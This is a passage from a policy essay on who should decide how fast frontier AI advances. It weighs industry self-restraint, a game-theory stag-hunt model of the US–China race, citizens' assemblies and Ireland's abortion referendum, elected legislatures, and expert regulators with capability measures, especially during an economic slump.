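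Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democracies would also seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

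OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that AI companies could not deal with the risks alone (Outlook Business, *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*). In November he proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

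Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. A slump would make self-policing harder. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that was losing customers and owed money to bondholders might not make the same choice. But struggling companies might welcome a shared limit, whether or not it improved safety, because it would save them the expense of keeping up.

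### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's essay proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace. They think the companies' promises cannot work without a trusted outsider. They see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and the second gives American companies an excuse not to slow down in the first. They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

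The stag stands for AI that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare stands for the lead that one country or company gains by racing on alone. The table shows invented payoffs for each outcome, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If American leaders expect China to hold back, they do better by holding back too (4 against 3). If they expect China to race, they do better by racing (2 against 0). In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is never credible. In a stag hunt, each side only needs enough confidence in the other. If p is the probability that China holds back, then

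> value of holding back = 4p
>
> value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. Landemore and Tang argue that verification and a witness whom every side believes could provide that much confidence. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival has little reason to trust the evaluators' verdict. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

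The argument depends on payoffs that not everyone accepts. Someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything would value racing alone at well above 4, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. A slump could have the same effect. In a recession, the American government might value the jobs and investment that come with racing by an extra 0.5, whatever China does. It would then need to be 83% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If the extra value were 1.5, racing would be better whether China held back (4.5 against 4) or raced (3.5 against 0), and a witness could not change the government's choice. Chinese leaders who understood this would race too, even if their own economy was healthy. Only a penalty for racing, or compensation for holding back, would restore the bargain.

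An investment crisis could help instead. If a crash in AI shares lowered the value of racing by 0.5, each side would need to be only 50% sure that the other would not race.

An assembly would also have trouble acting as a witness. Its members could not inspect a data centre, so they would depend on the evaluators for facts. Their advantage is having no stake in any company, although Chinese and American members might still side with their own governments or come under pressure from them. Citizens' assemblies have no track record in this role.

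### A global assembly on a short timetable

In August 2026, Landemore described a faster process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, then turn the answers into a draft within months. People would correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, with the United Nations as the natural convener.

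The first stage would rely on the companies whose race the assembly is supposed to judge. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a representative sample and that AI models are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. The later stages are meant to correct such distortions, but a short timetable might leave time for only the first stage.

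A global assembly would be less exposed to a slump in one country. If organisers chose members in proportion to population, about four in every hundred would be American, so a recession confined to the United States would hardly affect the vote. But an American who lost income because the assembly had slowed AI might reasonably ask why people from other countries should decide.

### Why should anyone else accept the result?

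The philosopher Cristina Lafont has developed that complaint into the main objection to giving assemblies power. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under, so others must justify those laws to them with reasons they can accept. Members of an assembly hear such reasons, but everyone else gets only the result. Lafont considers two arguments for why they should accept it.

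One argument is that discussion has improved the members' judgment. Lafont concludes that this argument leads to rule by an elite, to whom everyone else defers blindly. If better judgment is what counts, experts might judge better than the members, and organisers could exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they choose juries. It would also be hard to explain why we let uninformed voters choose governments.

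The other argument is that members resemble the public, so they probably reached the conclusion other people would have reached in their place. But discussion often changes members' views, and by the end they may no longer resemble the public. In Dublin in 2011, for example, assembly members turned against selling state assets, while people who had stayed at home did not. In a slump, members may not resemble the public even at the start, because people in hardship are less likely to come.

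Defenders of assemblies reply that this gap is the reason to hold them, since an assembly shows what the public might think if everyone had the time and information. They also argue that people need not defer to an assembly blindly, because they can read its reasons, see who took part and decide how far to trust it, as they do with courts and parliaments. Others add that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that an assembly may have less of it than an ideal democracy would but more than a handful of executives.

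Lafont would keep assemblies but not give them power. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, she defends using them to widen public participation. For example, a minority could use an assembly's verdict to challenge a settled majority, according to *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), which collects passages from her later book. If a recession pushed catastrophic AI risk out of the news, people still worried about it could use an assembly's report to bring it back.

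Her objection is weaker against Landemore's global assembly, because no court would enforce the assembly's decisions. Landemore compares its authority to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but many signatories violate. However, Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to face consequences, such as losing favourable deals on chips. Citizens of a poor country that depended on such deals would be bound in practice by a decision they had not made.

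### From the assembly to the ballot box in Ireland

Ireland deals with this problem by letting an assembly advise and voters decide. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 randomly chosen people spent five weekends discussing the country's near-total ban on abortion, according to Involve's *The Citizens' Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018). They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and people with personal experience of the issue, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restrictions up to certain stages of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee reviewed their recommendations and reported at the end of 2017. Parliament then called a referendum for May 2018, in which 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

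In a poll in May 2017, just after the assembly finished, only 23% of the public wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances. Involve, which runs assemblies itself, suggests that voters came to agree with the members after considering the matter more deeply. But the three percentages come from different questions. Someone who wanted abortion to be legal only in some circumstances would have said no to the pollster but could still have voted for repeal. The figures therefore do not show how many voters changed their minds, or whether the assembly influenced them. Many of its sessions were streamed online, and one member said she was relieved that the rest of the country had listened to the same facts, but this is only her impression.

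Survey experiments provide more evidence about trust. In *Scaling Up*, Germann and colleagues (2022) found that people consider a decision fairer, and more readily accept one they dislike, if a mini-public was involved, though mostly when the authorities follow its advice. A referendum also made the decision seem considerably more legitimate than a vote in parliament did. In a later experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann again found that involving a mini-public can make a process seem much more legitimate, but warned about even minor biases in who takes part. A shortage of unemployed members would be one such bias.

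In a slump, a government that convened an assembly on AI and then ignored it might gain no trust. A referendum would earn more, but it would leave the decision to millions of people who are worried about money and have not spent five weekends studying AI. When Ireland voted on abortion in 2018, its economy was growing and few voters expected the law to affect their income. Water charges, which did affect people's income, met mass protests even though the 2011 assembly had favoured them. If parliament has the last word, it can also leave a referendum result unimplemented, as happened with Iceland's proposed constitution.

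The slow pace of deliberation is another problem. The Irish process took 18 months from the first meeting to the vote, longer than the six to twelve months in Amodei's warning about AI swarms.

Ireland may yet hold a citizens' assembly on AI. The Irish parliament's committee on AI made this one of the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and repeated the call in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, cited teenagers' fears about their job prospects and an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government would have to convene the assembly. Its stated purpose is to consider how Ireland should deal with the changes AI brings, so like earlier assemblies it might say little about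 how fast AI should advance.

### Legislators who need votes

Elected legislatures have the strongest claim to consent, because voters can remove members who ignore them. Unlike an assembly or an agency, legislatures can also raise taxes to compensate people who lose income when AI slows down or speeds up. That would let them address the fear for jobs and the danger of catastrophe together.

But legislators who depend on voters will also respond to their short-term worries. Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years. Voters will notice before the next election if a law slowing AI stops work on a data centre, but nobody will ever know if it prevents a catastrophe. In a recession, legislators would have most to gain from measures that help workers quickly and visibly, such as a tax on automation, even if these did not restrict research on the most dangerous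 systems. Majorities also tend to shrink after a banking crisis, which would make any difficult law harder to pass.

Despite these incentives, legislators do sometimes accept losses now to avoid harm later. They can also limit the effect of changing their minds later, for example by having several legislatures regulate the same companies. In a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes approvingly, Amodei says he wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that American states could go further. If Congress then weakened the federal rules in a slump, stricter state laws would still apply. However, a national slump would put state legislators under similar pressure, and many of them would be competing for the same data centres.

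### Experts and rules fixed in advance

A legislature can also hand the decision to people who do not need votes. Many countries let a central bank set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before an election, even if that causes inflation later. The politicians choose the goal, often inflation of 2%, and appointed officials decide how to reach it.

The AI industry has asked for an expert regulator for years. In 2023, Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both urged Congress to create an agency like the one that approves medicines. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) replied in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that such agencies might be part of the solution, but that the world also needed to plan for global deliberation by citizens. In June 2026, Amodei proposed following the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the most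 advanced AI systems undergoing technical testing as aircraft do.

A regulator with these powers could judge whether a system is safe without considering whether the economy needs it. That would make its decisions steadier in a slump, but a crisis could still affect officials' judgment. The Italian public employees became as cautious as everyone else in 2009, even though their incomes were secure. A legislature that wanted growth could also cut the agency's budget or change its goal. Outside supervision can also fail, as it did before the crash of 2008, when examiners were working inside America's largest banks.

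AI also lacks an agreed measure like the inflation rate. Pachocki's proposed limits rely partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but points out that the score does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. These measures are closer to Amodei's concerns, but nobody has agreed what levels would be too high.

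Choosing those levels means deciding how much risk to accept, and voters have never authorized regulators to make that decision. An assembly could make it before a crisis begins. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that one assembly could set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly in an emergency, and another could later judge whether they stayed within them. If a legislature wrote those limits into law, elected members would remain responsible for them, and officials would not have to guess what the public would tolerate.

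Rules written in good times have a drawback, though. People who become poorer can have good reason to give up less income for safety than they would have before, and a fixed rule would override that change of mind as if it were a passing mood. One solution is for the law to bar companies from training a more capable system until evaluators confirm that people can monitor the current ones, while the legislature decides each year how much to pay those who lose income as a result. In a slump, the legislature could then raise the payments without lowering the safety standard, if it could find the money.
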